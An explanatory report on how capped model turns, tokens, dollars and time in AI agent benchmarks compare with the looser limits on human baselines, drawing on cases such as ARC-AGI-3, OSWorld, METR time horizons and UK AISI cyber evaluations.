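# Interaction budgets in agent evaluations: capped model turns, uncapped human attempts, and what they do to comparisons

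## What is an interaction budget, and in what sense is a human attempt uncapped?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, clicking on a screen, searching the web or making a move in a game. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks limit how much an agent can interact with each task, and this limit is the interaction budget. Designers set it in turns, actions, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), minutes or dollars. An agent that reaches the limit has to stop, even if it hasn't finished the task.

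Many benchmarks also report a human baseline, which is the score people got on the same tasks. The people and the agents rarely work under the same limits, yet readers tend to treat the gap between their scores as how far AI still has to improve. A benchmark might stop an agent after 50 turns and give a person half an hour, and it isn't obvious which limit is stricter.

### The agent loop

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "model" and "agent", which people use interchangeably in everyday talk. The model is the language model alone, which has no memory between calls and cannot act. The harness is the software around it, which passes it observations, carries out its tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a file) and manages what stays in its memory. Together, the model and harness make up the agent. The harness runs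 a loop. In each pass, called a turn, the model reads the current state and decides on an action, then the harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation.

Anthropic's documentation for agent developers gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. On turn 1 the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. On turn 2 it opens two files. On turn 3 it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they pass. On turn 4 it writes a closing message and calls no tool, which ends the loop. The run takes four turns and five tool calls. A cap of two turns would have stopped it before the edit. A cap of three would have left the file repaired and every test passing, but with an error status and no final message. Whether that run counted as a success would depend on whether the benchmark checks the files or the reply.

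A run can end because the agent submits an answer, because something fails (the program crashes, or the player loses the game), or because the budget runs out. Benchmarks differ in how they treat a run that hits its budget, so the same unfinished work can lower the average score in one benchmark and not affect it in another. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, maintains evaluation software in which a limit causes an early exit, not an error. The software scores whatever output exists then, and according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits* the verdict is nearly always "incorrect". Wiedmann and colleagues give an unfinished run no score and report the completion rate separately. In *HippoCamp*, a benchmark of questions about a person's own files, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) rerun a query after a hard timeout but not after a wrong answer. In *ToolTurns*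 (2026), a benchmark of conversations with a simulated user, an agent that exhausts its search budget gets one last call to write an answer from what it has found.

### Units that do not convert

A budget in one unit usually can't be converted into a budget in another, and some of the units differ in size from one benchmark to the next.

Evaluations count interaction in different units. UK AISI counts each top-level call to the model as one turn and counts messages separately, because a turn that calls tools often produces several. In *ToolTurns*, a single turn of the dialogue contains a whole search loop of up to 15 messages. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), a comparison of automated research systems, sets its ceilings in "hops", and one hop may cover a phase with many model or tool calls. The paper therefore warns against treating the ceilings as a constant across systems.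 *AGIBenchmark* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by counting the requests that actually reach the model and the tool calls that actually run, regardless of what the agent's software reports as an iteration.

An action is an input that changes the state of the task. Thinking doesn't count, and in ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that is this report's main case, neither do tool calls that leave the game unchanged. How much a single action does varies widely between benchmarks. *Embodied Playground* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robotics, allows 109,800 actions for solving a Rubik's cube, but the robot takes 30 control commands a second, so the allowance comes to 61 minutes of simulated movement. In OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop chores such as duplicating two slides in a presentation, most tasks need fewer than ten clicks or text inputs, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*.

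The amount of computation a token budget allows depends on which tokens it counts, even though tokens look like a more uniform measure. The model normally rereads the conversation on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, ten turns process 55,000 tokens and thirty turns process 465,000, so three times the turns use more than eight times the tokens. UK AISI's software counts all tokens by default, but the evaluator can choose to count only what the model writes, which excludes the tokens it rereads.

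A dollar cap also depends on each model's prices. An example price file in the same manual lists output tokens at $0.50 per million for one model and $10 per million for another. Ignoring input costs, a $2 cap buys 4 million output tokens from the cheaper model and 200,000 from the more expensive one. Sometimes a run has no individual price. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports tokens but no dollar figures because its experiments ran on subscription accounts.

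Clock time, like a count of actions, applies to both people and agents, which makes it attractive for comparisons. Wiedmann and colleagues chose it for a different reason. Their agents operate scientific software, where a step can be anything from a quick file read to work that normally takes hours, such as retraining a specialist model, but here must fit within a budget of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. A step cap would count these steps equally, and a token cap would limit the agent's writing but not the running of code, which takes up most of the time. The drawback of clock time is that it also depends on hardware speed and time spent waiting in queues. *AGIBenchmark* accounts for hardware speed by basing its time limits on the slowest model in the test, which writes about seven tokens a second, and adding a margin of at least half. UK AISI's software offers a "working time" limit that excludes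 most waiting, such as for a busy server or a person's approval.

The ratio of actions to turns matters most for what follows, and it is probably the least fixed of these ratios. An agent that drives a screen the way a person does may spend one turn on each click, while an agent that writes programs can fit a long series of steps into one turn. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 by writing programs. It writes a search routine in Python, finds a path through the level, and sends the whole path at once. The game still counts every move on that path, and on the levels it cleared in one full run, the agent used a median of 0.77 times the human number of actions. Neither a low nor a high turn count would be good evidence of how efficiently it used actions.

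Agents can also use scripts outside puzzle games. OSWorld is meant to test the use of a graphical screen, but Epoch AI found that about 15% of its tasks require only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with typed commands and Python. The number of turns for nearly half of the benchmark therefore depends heavily on whether the agent clicks or writes code.

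Many evaluators respond by setting several caps at once. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models writing engineering simulations, limits each trial to 2 million tokens and 7,200 seconds, and each agent to 200 steps. One of the harnesses also has a $75 cap, but it was not binding, meaning that it never ended a run and so had no effect on the scores. Readers therefore learn little from a long list of limits unless the evaluator also reports which ones ended runs, and how often.

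### Caps and penalties

A cap ends the run, whereas a scoring penalty lets it continue but deducts credit for extra actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on its games, describes both. The scoring formula squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. The software also stops the agent at five times the human count.

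A reader who finds a penalty too harsh can rescore the run with a milder formula, because the log still records that the agent finished and how many actions it took. A run stopped by a cap can't be rescored this way, since the agent might have finished on the next step or might never have finished.

A very tight cap acts much like an all-or-nothing penalty. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) calculates the minimum number of tool calls needed to solve each task and allows two more. An agent that wastes three calls fails, and the software ends the episode as soon as the agent can no longer succeed within the limit. Staying within the budget is therefore part of the skill being tested. A cap of several hundred steps on a task that takes twenty is there to stop an agent that has got stuck.

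Whether the agent knows its turn limit also matters. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the prompt includes the limit and the number of turns remaining. The caps range from 10 turns for database queries to 70 for a grid-navigation game. Knowing the limit lets a model hurry or submit partial work, while a model without that information may still be exploring when the run stops.

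### Three ways for a human attempt to be uncapped

People who call the human side of a comparison "uncapped" may mean any of three things, each of which helps the person attempting the task in a different way.

- **No limit on moves.** Within one attempt the person may click, undo and wander as much as they like. This buys exploration, which is worth most when the task hides its own rules.
- **No limit on attempts.** The person may start the task over from the beginning. A fresh start gives luck another chance, and the person also remembers what went wrong.
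- **No limit on time.** The person may stare at the screen for as long as it takes. Thinking costs a person no moves. It costs a model tokens and seconds, so depending on the unit it may or may not eat into the model's budget.

A baseline can be open in one of these respects and strict in the others. The human tests in *ARC-AGI-3* set no stated cap on moves, but they allowed one attempt per game, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. Even "one attempt" needs a footnote there, since players could restart the current level whenever they wanted. (Agents can restart a level too, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* notes that each restart counts as an action.)

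Researchers sometimes don't report whether human attempts were capped. For *UI-CUBE*, a benchmark of office software, Cristescu, Park and colleagues (2025) asked people who had never used the applications to complete the tasks by hand. They report how long these people took and how many steps they used, but not whether time, moves or attempts were limited.

Few human baselines are likely to be open in all three respects, if only because testers pay people for their time and people get tired. Usually the agent has a limit on turns while the person has a limit on time, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

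### A form filled in three ways

Suppose a benchmark task is to enter a customer's details into a long web form, mostly by choosing from menus, and submit it. The benchmark stops agents at 30 turns and gives people ten minutes.

A person completes a web form in 40 clicks and about two minutes. A screen-driving agent, which looks at a screenshot and sends one click per turn, makes the same 40 clicks, so it needs 40 turns. A script-writing agent reads the page's code on turn 1, runs a script that fills in every field and submits the form on turn 2, and confirms the result on turn 3.

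Under the 30-turn cap the screen-driving agent stops ten clicks short with the form unsubmitted, and scores zero. It made no mistakes and was, click for click, as efficient as the person. The results table would show a success for the person, a success for the script-writer and a failure for the screen-driver, and a reader could easily conclude that the screen-driver can't fill in forms. Other rules give other tables, although nobody's ability has changed:

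| Rule (invented) | Person | Screen-driving agent | Script-writing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 turns, agents only | Finishes | Runs out | Finishes |
| 30 actions, everyone | Runs out | Runs out | Runs out if each field counts as an action; finishes if the script counts as one |
| 10 minutes, everyone | Finishes | Finishes if a turn averages under 15 seconds | Finishes if its three turns fit in the time |
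| No cap, but less credit for every click beyond 40 | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit |

The invented numbers favor the screen-driving agent. On the complex office tasks of Cristescu and colleagues, the human baseline was 41.4 steps, close to the 40 clicks in the example, but the agents they tested took 1.2 to 2.1 times as many. At one step per turn, that is roughly 50 to 87 turns, so even a cap of 60 would cut off the slower agents.

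## Why do benchmark designers cap the number of model turns?

The caps vary a lot. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), which evaluates a method for improving agents on several public benchmarks, allows 600 steps for finding obscure facts on the web, 500 for one set of software repairs, and any number of steps within three hours for command-line work. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gives agents 250 steps and two hours for a different set of software repairs. Other benchmarks stop an agent after 10 or 20 steps.

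Designers have four main reasons for setting a cap: runs cost money, some runs never finish, a test that models nearly always pass can't rank them, and efficiency may be part of the skill under test. These reasons don't all justify the same cap.

### Cost

An agent can often raise its score just by trying again. A language model's output varies from one call to the next, so when a task comes with a way to check answers, such as test cases for a program, the agent can keep generating until something passes. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for controlling cost. It cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on a first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, with no natural stopping point in that range.

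Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate coding agents with simple baselines on 164 short programming problems. One baseline called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, and made the output a little more random each time. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost more than 50 times as much as this baseline. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if they don't care about the money, because they can't tell from accuracy alone whether an agent has a better design or just retried more. They also mention that the developers of SWE-Agent, which repairs software, set an early hard cap of $4 per run, enough for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

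Evaluators can control for cost without a cap, though. The 2024 paper mostly recommends plotting accuracy against cost, so that readers can see how much each extra point of accuracy cost. A cap instead protects the evaluator's own budget. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) gives a buyer one budget for comparing candidate agents and a separate limit on what the chosen agent may cost to run. A turn cap that an evaluator sets to save money may have little to do with what a user would be willing to pay.

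Agent evaluations are expensive enough to explain the caps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000. ARC-AGI-3 cuts runs off at five times the human action count, also because of cost. Repeating runs to measure reliability adds to the expense, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight repeats of everything on the leaderboard would cost about $320,000. The timeout-cascade study ran each task only once for this reason, even with its caps in place. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between longer runs and more runs.

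By 2026 reporting cost was established but not universal. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists a dollar figure beside every score. On the web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one harness scored 42.3% for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in another scored 40.0% for $1,577. The Princeton team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. Most other leaderboards still leave cost out, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

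There are several objections to cost caps. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argued in 2024 that dollars suit a buyer choosing a product but are a poor unit for researchers comparing models, because prices fall. The price of OpenAI's o3 has dropped by 80% since its release, so a $4 cap now buys five times as many o3 tokens. Under the same cap, a model could fail a task one year and pass it the next with no change in ability.

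A tight cap can also change what the benchmark measures. In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 data-science competitions and have 24 hours to train models for each, which adds up to 1,800 hours of GPU time. Cutting the limit to two hours per competition would save most of the money, but the benchmark would then measure how well agents do when they can train models only briefly. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that tight caps on such benchmarks save money only by narrowing what they measure.

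Using more compute doesn't always improve accuracy. In the 2026 leaderboard paper, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons with lower effort. The concern that an agent could keep improving its score indefinitely by retrying is strongest where the agent can check its own answers.

Two alternatives keep more information than a low turn cap. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, sets a dollar limit per run and doesn't tell the agents what it is. Since the limit can't influence how they work, the same runs also give the success rate at every lower limit, though higher limits would need new runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting early in a run whether the agent will succeed. An unfinished run then counts as its predicted result instead of an automatic failure. On three benchmarks, this cut steps and tokens substantially while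 preserving each agent's success rate and the overall ranking.

### Runs that never finish

Some agents keep working without reaching an answer, and a cap is the simplest way to stop them. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to forecast outcomes such as which of four new papers would collect the most citations, using only a frozen set of earlier evidence, and allowed them 15, 30 or 50 messages. The runs that used up their messages clustered in the hardest settings, where agents searched, checked and backtracked without settling on an answer.

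To find out what was going wrong, the researchers had a language model read the logs of 1,759 runs. It classified 504 of them (29%) as incomplete. In 283 of these, looping was the main cause or used up the budget. The model attributed another 145 to budget exhaustion without mentioning loops. Most of the incomplete runs were therefore probably stuck, but a large minority may just have been slow.

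Clustering in hard settings fits both explanations. Hard tasks produce more loops, and they also take more steps to solve. A turn cap can't tell these apart, and the results at different limits suggest that both were common. All eleven models gained between 12 and 29 points when the limit rose from 15 messages to 50. Most of that came by 30 messages for some models and not for others:

| Model | Accuracy at 30 messages | Accuracy at 50 messages | Average tokens per evaluation run, 30 → 50 |
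|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 41.2% | 8.2M → 15.0M |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.8% | 55.8% | 5.2M → 8.9M |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.3% | 40.1% | 2.1M → 2.0M |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 53.6% | 3.1M → 3.2M |

The token counts help explain the accuracy figures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used about the same number of tokens under both limits, so few of their runs can have needed more than 30 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly twice as many tokens under the higher limit, and its accuracy rose by 13 points. For Opus, a 30-message cap justified as protection against loops would have cut off a lot of productive work.

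Ye and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers should treat both budgets and explicit stopping rules as central design choices. A rule that ends a run after the agent repeats the same search several times would catch many loops without penalizing an agent that is slow but still making progress.

### Keeping the test hard enough to measure

UK AISI caps models for a different reason, to keep its test from being too easy. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons for hacking tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. UK AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert, runs the models on all the tasks, and looks at how success changes with length. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours.

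A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, so it can be calculated only if the model fails some tasks. If a model solves nearly everything, including the longest tasks, we can conclude only that its horizon is longer than the test covers. UK AISI says it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate time horizons.

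UK AISI states that the cap, along with a deliberately simple harness, artificially lowers success rates and understates what the models can do. In separate tests on simulated company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that. It also includes the budget in its results, reporting that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

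The main benefit of a fixed cap is that results stay comparable over time, since a model from 2024 and one from 2026 get the same number of tokens. But UK AISI notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so the cap probably lowers their scores more than those of older models. If so, its estimate that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026 is more likely to understate the pace of progress than to overstate it, at least for models given a generous budget.

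The cap is also becoming less effective. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the limit. An even lower cap would bring back some failures, but the results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones, and the test would be less representative of what an attacker could do. Harder tasks are the better remedy, and UK AISI is building them, but they take much more work than changing a setting, particularly when human experts have to spend a day or more on each task to provide a baseline.

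### Efficiency and resemblance to real use

Sometimes designers want the cap to count against slow agents. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SynthDCB, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated devices in a home, a car or a phone. A typical request is to cool the bedroom to 22 °C before 22:00 and dim the bedside lamp. The benchmark stops agents after 20 turns, partly to emphasize finishing efficiently. Someone who asks a voice assistant to adjust the bedroom presumably doesn't want it to spend 50 turns reading device menus.

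The researchers found that in many runs, the agent kept going after it had already done enough to meet the goal. They cut runs off at turn 10, let the simulated home keep running, and checked which goals were eventually met. Depending on the model, this success rate was 19 to 45 percentage points higher than the share of goals in runs that had both succeeded and ended by turn 10.

Still, a turn cap only roughly approximates a user's patience. In SynthDCB, actions and turns take no simulated time by default, so an agent that sets the air conditioner correctly on turn 18 meets the deadline as easily as one that does so on turn 4. An agent that needs 21 turns fails because the cap is 20. A real user would notice the delay grow gradually with each turn.

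Efficiency can also have a score of its own. In *EpiBench*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can follow a human research workflow: finding papers, reading figures and tables, and combining what they have found. For each successful episode, the researchers divide the number of tool calls by the fewest that would have been enough. Human experts averaged 1.01, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.30 and Grok-4.1 averaged 3.07. A reader can see from this that Grok was wasteful even when it got everything right. (The measure leaves out failed episodes, so it can't show how wasteful an agent was when it ran out of steps.)

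Very tight caps make it hard to tell waste from caution. *DetourBench* (2026) allows 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest solution needs, so a task with a 12-step solution gets 18. In its main test, 95 of the 99 failed runs used up the budget, but only 7.6% of the steps in failed runs were duplicate or invalid. Most of the others were new, valid lookups, which might mean that agents were sensibly ruling out similar-looking candidates. The paper doesn't separate reasonable checking from avoidable exploration, and it tests no other multiplier.

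A cap can even stop agents that meet the designers' own standard of efficiency. In the hardest condition of *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), a DeepSeek agent with its full conversation history stayed within twice the reference number of tool calls in all ten runs, but the 24-turn limit ended seven of them.

### How designers choose the number

Designers usually try a few budgets and look for a plateau, where a larger budget no longer raises the score. Dong and colleagues tested limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. The share of episodes that agents completed rose between 5 and 10 but barely changed between 10 and 15. Failures from running out of steps also fell sharply up to 10 and only slightly after that. Their default is 10 steps for each question in an episode, plus one last chance to answer from what the agent has already found.

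This is reasonable evidence that 5 calls were too few, but weaker evidence that 10 are enough, because the next budget was only five calls higher. An agent that needs 12 calls to recover from a mistake could recover with a limit of 15 but not 10, while one that needs 30 would fail to recover under either limit.

Zhu and colleagues ran five of the strongest models on the tasks that involve reaching a goal such as a room temperature, and found that most of the curves had largely flattened by turn 20. They then took the 83 runs that the limit had stopped, restored each one from its saved state, and let it continue to as many as 50 turns. Each GPT model gained 0.13 percentage points, DeepSeek gained 3.1, and Gemini gained 14.7.

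The GPT models gained almost nothing from a longer limit. They ran every task three times, so the 259 goals gave each model 777 chances, and a gain of 0.13 points is one extra goal. DeepSeek and Gemini ran each task once, so their gains come to about 8 and 38 goals. Zhu and colleagues accurately conclude that 20 turns balances performance and cost "for most selected models", but a longer limit would have let Gemini reach about another seventh of the goals.

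The 14.7-point gain is in goals reached, not in the benchmark's overall score. Even if each extra goal had turned a failed task into a success, 38 tasks out of 2,560 would add only about 1.5 points overall. The full effect could be larger, because the researchers didn't extend runs on the other kinds of task. Some of the gain may also have come from a corrected parser rather than from the extra turns. In the continued runs, the parser, which is the part of the harness that reads the model's replies, accepted multi-line reasoning that the original had rejected.

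### Why a cap can fit most models and still bind one

A cap limits a model only if the model's runs would have lasted longer without it, so a designer learns little about the cap's effect by looking at the typical model. Across the five SynthDCB models, the median gain from extra turns was 0.13 points, while the mean gain was about 3.6, nearly all of it from Gemini.

Differences in how much models get done per turn are probably a large part of the explanation. SynthDCB measures this by dividing the number of conditions and answers an agent gets right by the number of turns. Over the whole test, every GPT model from GPT-5.6 onward scored between 0.63 and 0.78, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.54 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, presumably the Gemini model in the extended runs, scored 0.50. The two models that gained most from extra turns were thus the two that achieved least per turn. Yet Gemini 3.8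 Flash had the highest overall success rate of all 22 models, at 88.8%. A turn cap penalizes a model for getting less done per turn, regardless of how often it is right.

Plateaus also go out of date, because designers find them by testing existing models, and a new model may be able to use turns that earlier ones would have wasted. *AGIBenchmark* had a similar problem before its rules were final. Its designers had already chosen the widest limits on their list, but trial runs in November 2026 showed that the two limits on output length were cutting off successful work by models that reason at length by default, so the designers raised both.

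Checking whether a cap lowered a model's score takes two steps. The first is to count how often each model reaches the cap, instead of averaging across models. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) does this for tool calls within a turn, comparing caps of 25 and 80 and measuring how often agents hit them. But a high count doesn't prove that the cap lowered the score, since a looping agent will exhaust any budget. The second step is therefore to rerun or continue the stopped runs with a higher cap.

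*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarizing medical evidence, reran the 24 tasks on which at least one agent had reached its 40-message limit, giving the three most affected agents 80 messages. One of them still ran out in 7 of its 24 attempts. Another, muse-glimmer, scored 0.569 with 80 messages, about the same as the 0.562 that a rival had scored with 40. The rival had reached the original limit only once in 40 tasks. The researchers concluded that their ranking depended on the message budget and declined to report it as a property of the models.

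## What limits do the humans in the comparison face?

Readers of a benchmark report often can't tell what limits the human participants faced. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only 49 of the papers give a human baseline. Of those, 28 don't report how many people took part, and only one reports a time limit.

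In the audited benchmarks, the model looks at a picture and answers once, so there are no turns to cap. The audit therefore doesn't show how well agent benchmarks document their human scores. Agent benchmarks have more to document, since a person working through a long task can run out of time, moves, attempts or patience. Kang and colleagues add that the undocumented human studies may have been careful. Even so, readers can't reconstruct what the people were allowed to do.

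To test how much viewing conditions affect scores, the same researchers had 153 people answer 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. In the main study, each question had two possible answers. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second.

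Even in the more generous condition, people saw each image at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while people in this study scored 60.6% with the question in advance and no time limit. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples of questions and different answer formats, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to make out on the screen.

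### Time and pay

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, gives the most detailed account of human limits. It popularized the time horizon, which UK AISI uses for hacking tasks. The time horizon is measured in human working time, so any peculiarity in how people worked affects every model's result.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected over 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most of the people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. On the longer tasks they worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The rules differed between the three sets of tasks that make up the test:

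| Tasks | People | Time and pay | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST: 97 tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors | Pay for up to 8 hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others | Reach a target score, with some AI tools forbidden |
| RE-Bench: 7 machine-learning research tasks | The same pool of contractors | A fixed 8 hours | Get the highest score they could, with AI tools allowed |
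| SWAA: 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | A timer that stopped when they answered | Choose once on multiple-choice questions; on the others, keep trying or skip |

A "two-hour task" and an "eight-hour task" on the resulting scale can therefore mean different things. The two-hour figure is how long successful contractors took when they had a reason to hurry. The eight-hour task may come from RE-Bench, whose tasks METR counts as eight hours because that is how long it gave people. METR set the success threshold for RE-Bench at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

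The clock also runs while people do things that have little to do with the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. They also spent over a quarter of their time refreshing their memory of things a model can usually recall immediately, such as how to forward a network port.

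Agents in these tests have limits on tokens and time instead. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff check after the runs whether the model's token budget was large enough. The agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A time limit that is tight for a contractor could therefore be loose for an agent.

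### What happens to failed attempts

METR started with roughly 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks and kept 286 successful ones. It rates each task by the geometric mean time of its successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, they would have needed many more attempts per task to work out how the chance of success grows with time on each task. Second, many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up without a clear reason, perhaps because they got bored or were interrupted.

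Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter, though. In an invented example, four contractors try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after 5 and 6 hours. METR's rule uses only the first two times and rates the task at their geometric mean, 3 hours. But the other two had already worked for at least 5 hours without finishing, so the typical contractor needs more than 4.5 hours. A model that solves this task gets credit for a 3-hour task, and its time horizon comes out too short.

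So the comparison is biased against the models. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR described how to correct for this using survival analysis, a family of statistical methods from medicine that can handle patients who leave a trial before it ends. An attempt that fails after five hours would count as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. METR expects this to increase the measured task lengths. But if the person failed for lack of expertise, extra time might not have helped, and the correction would overestimate the task's length.

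The bias is probably largest for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed. Many of those tasks have no usable human time, so METR relies on estimates. Errors in these times matter more for recent models, whose horizons fall among the long tasks, than for the long-run trend. Task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000, so a moderate error at one end hardly changes the trend's slope. The January note mentions a colleague's concern that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

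Other benchmarks count failed attempts against the human score, which can bias the comparison the other way. OSWorld, which tests desktop chores, does this. So does the office software benchmark of Cristescu and colleagues, where people new to the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks but only 61.2% of the complex ones. If some of them stopped because they were tired or confused, the human score is lower than it would have been had they persisted, and the models look better by comparison.

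*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) consists of 70 text games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. Its results chart shows humans at 100% because every game had at least one player who beat it on a first attempt. This doesn't mean that a typical person beats all 70 games, or even that any one person did. A game that only one player in ten beat would count the same as a game that everyone beat.

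The closest equivalent for models is to count a game as beaten if any model beat it. By that measure, the models in the benchmark's basic harness beat 57 of the 70 games, while the strongest single model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50. Comparing 57 with 70 is fairer than comparing 50 with 70, but the number of tries still differs, since most models played each game only once and the comparison leaves out how many people tried each game. Battleday and colleagues say they used the human games only to confirm that people could win, not to learn about human performance in general, but readers could easily mistake the line on the chart for an average.

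### Moves and attempts

*DiG-bench* comes closer than most benchmarks to giving people and agents the same budget of moves. Both have a step limit on each level, lose a life when they run out of steps, and lose the game when they run out of lives. Many games also have a sandbox where players can experiment under a large, separate step limit. On levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat, people took 49 steps on average and Gemini took 46.

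The agents also have a limit outside the game. Most runs of commercial models stop once they have cost $200 ($100 for GPT-5.5), and several other models have 12 hours per game. A run that reaches its cap counts as a loss, even if the agent still has lives and steps left. People were told to take their time, with a suggestion to use pen and paper. Some played for more than an hour without a break, and one wrote on the feedback form about trying to solve the puzzles during dinner.

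How much these caps affect the scores depends on how many runs reached them. An agent that runs out of money on the last level loses the game, but a person who gets bored and quits on that level doesn't affect the human result as long as someone else wins.

In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had computer science students do the tasks without having seen them or the software before. The students completed 72.36%, or 267 of the 369 tasks, which is consistent with one scored attempt at each. The models had 15 steps per task, and the best completed 12.24%. The budget for models has since grown, while the human score has stayed the same.

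Cristescu and colleagues write that by November 2025 developers were reporting results with 50 steps, 100 steps or no limit, and that scores had risen to between about 60% and 70%. Better models explain part of the rise, but the earlier cap of 15 steps had also been tight. Cristescu and colleagues cite a study in which agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people. At that rate, a task that takes a person nine steps, which is within the usual range for OSWorld, would take an agent about 13 to 24.

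The number of attempts also differed. Agent S3 scored 62.6% with a single run per task and 69.9% when it could make ten runs and keep the best. The second figure is within three points of the human score, but the students appear to have had one attempt each. The human score would surely have been higher if ten students had tried each task and only the best result had counted.

A time limit would have been much harder on the agents than OSWorld's step limits, although the low early caps did hold them back. Agents take tens of minutes over tasks that people finish in a few, and *OSWorld-Human* (2025) attributes 75% to 94% of one leading agent's time to model calls for planning the next step or reflecting on the last one. Under a ten-minute limit, agents could fail many tasks that they complete comfortably within 100 steps.

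The students' score of 72.36% also comes from OSWorld's 2024 tasks, which have since been revised. Some of those tasks were presumably broken or unclear, which would have cost the students points. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, revised the benchmark after collecting about 300 reported problems. OSWorld's website dates that revision to July 2025 and the release of a new version, OSWorld 2.0, to June 2026. The students' score is no longer the right human figure to compare with a current model's score on the revised tasks, and the scores from November 2025 are too old to show how current models compare.

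Other benchmarks state a cap for models but no limit for humans. In *What to Ask Next?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on "turtle soup" puzzles, in which a player hears the strange ending of a story and works out the rest by asking yes-or-no questions. Models could ask 30 questions. Four experienced players covered all 400 Chinese puzzles, and the researchers recorded how many questions they asked. The paper's description of the human baseline mentions no cap on questions, no time limit and no pay.

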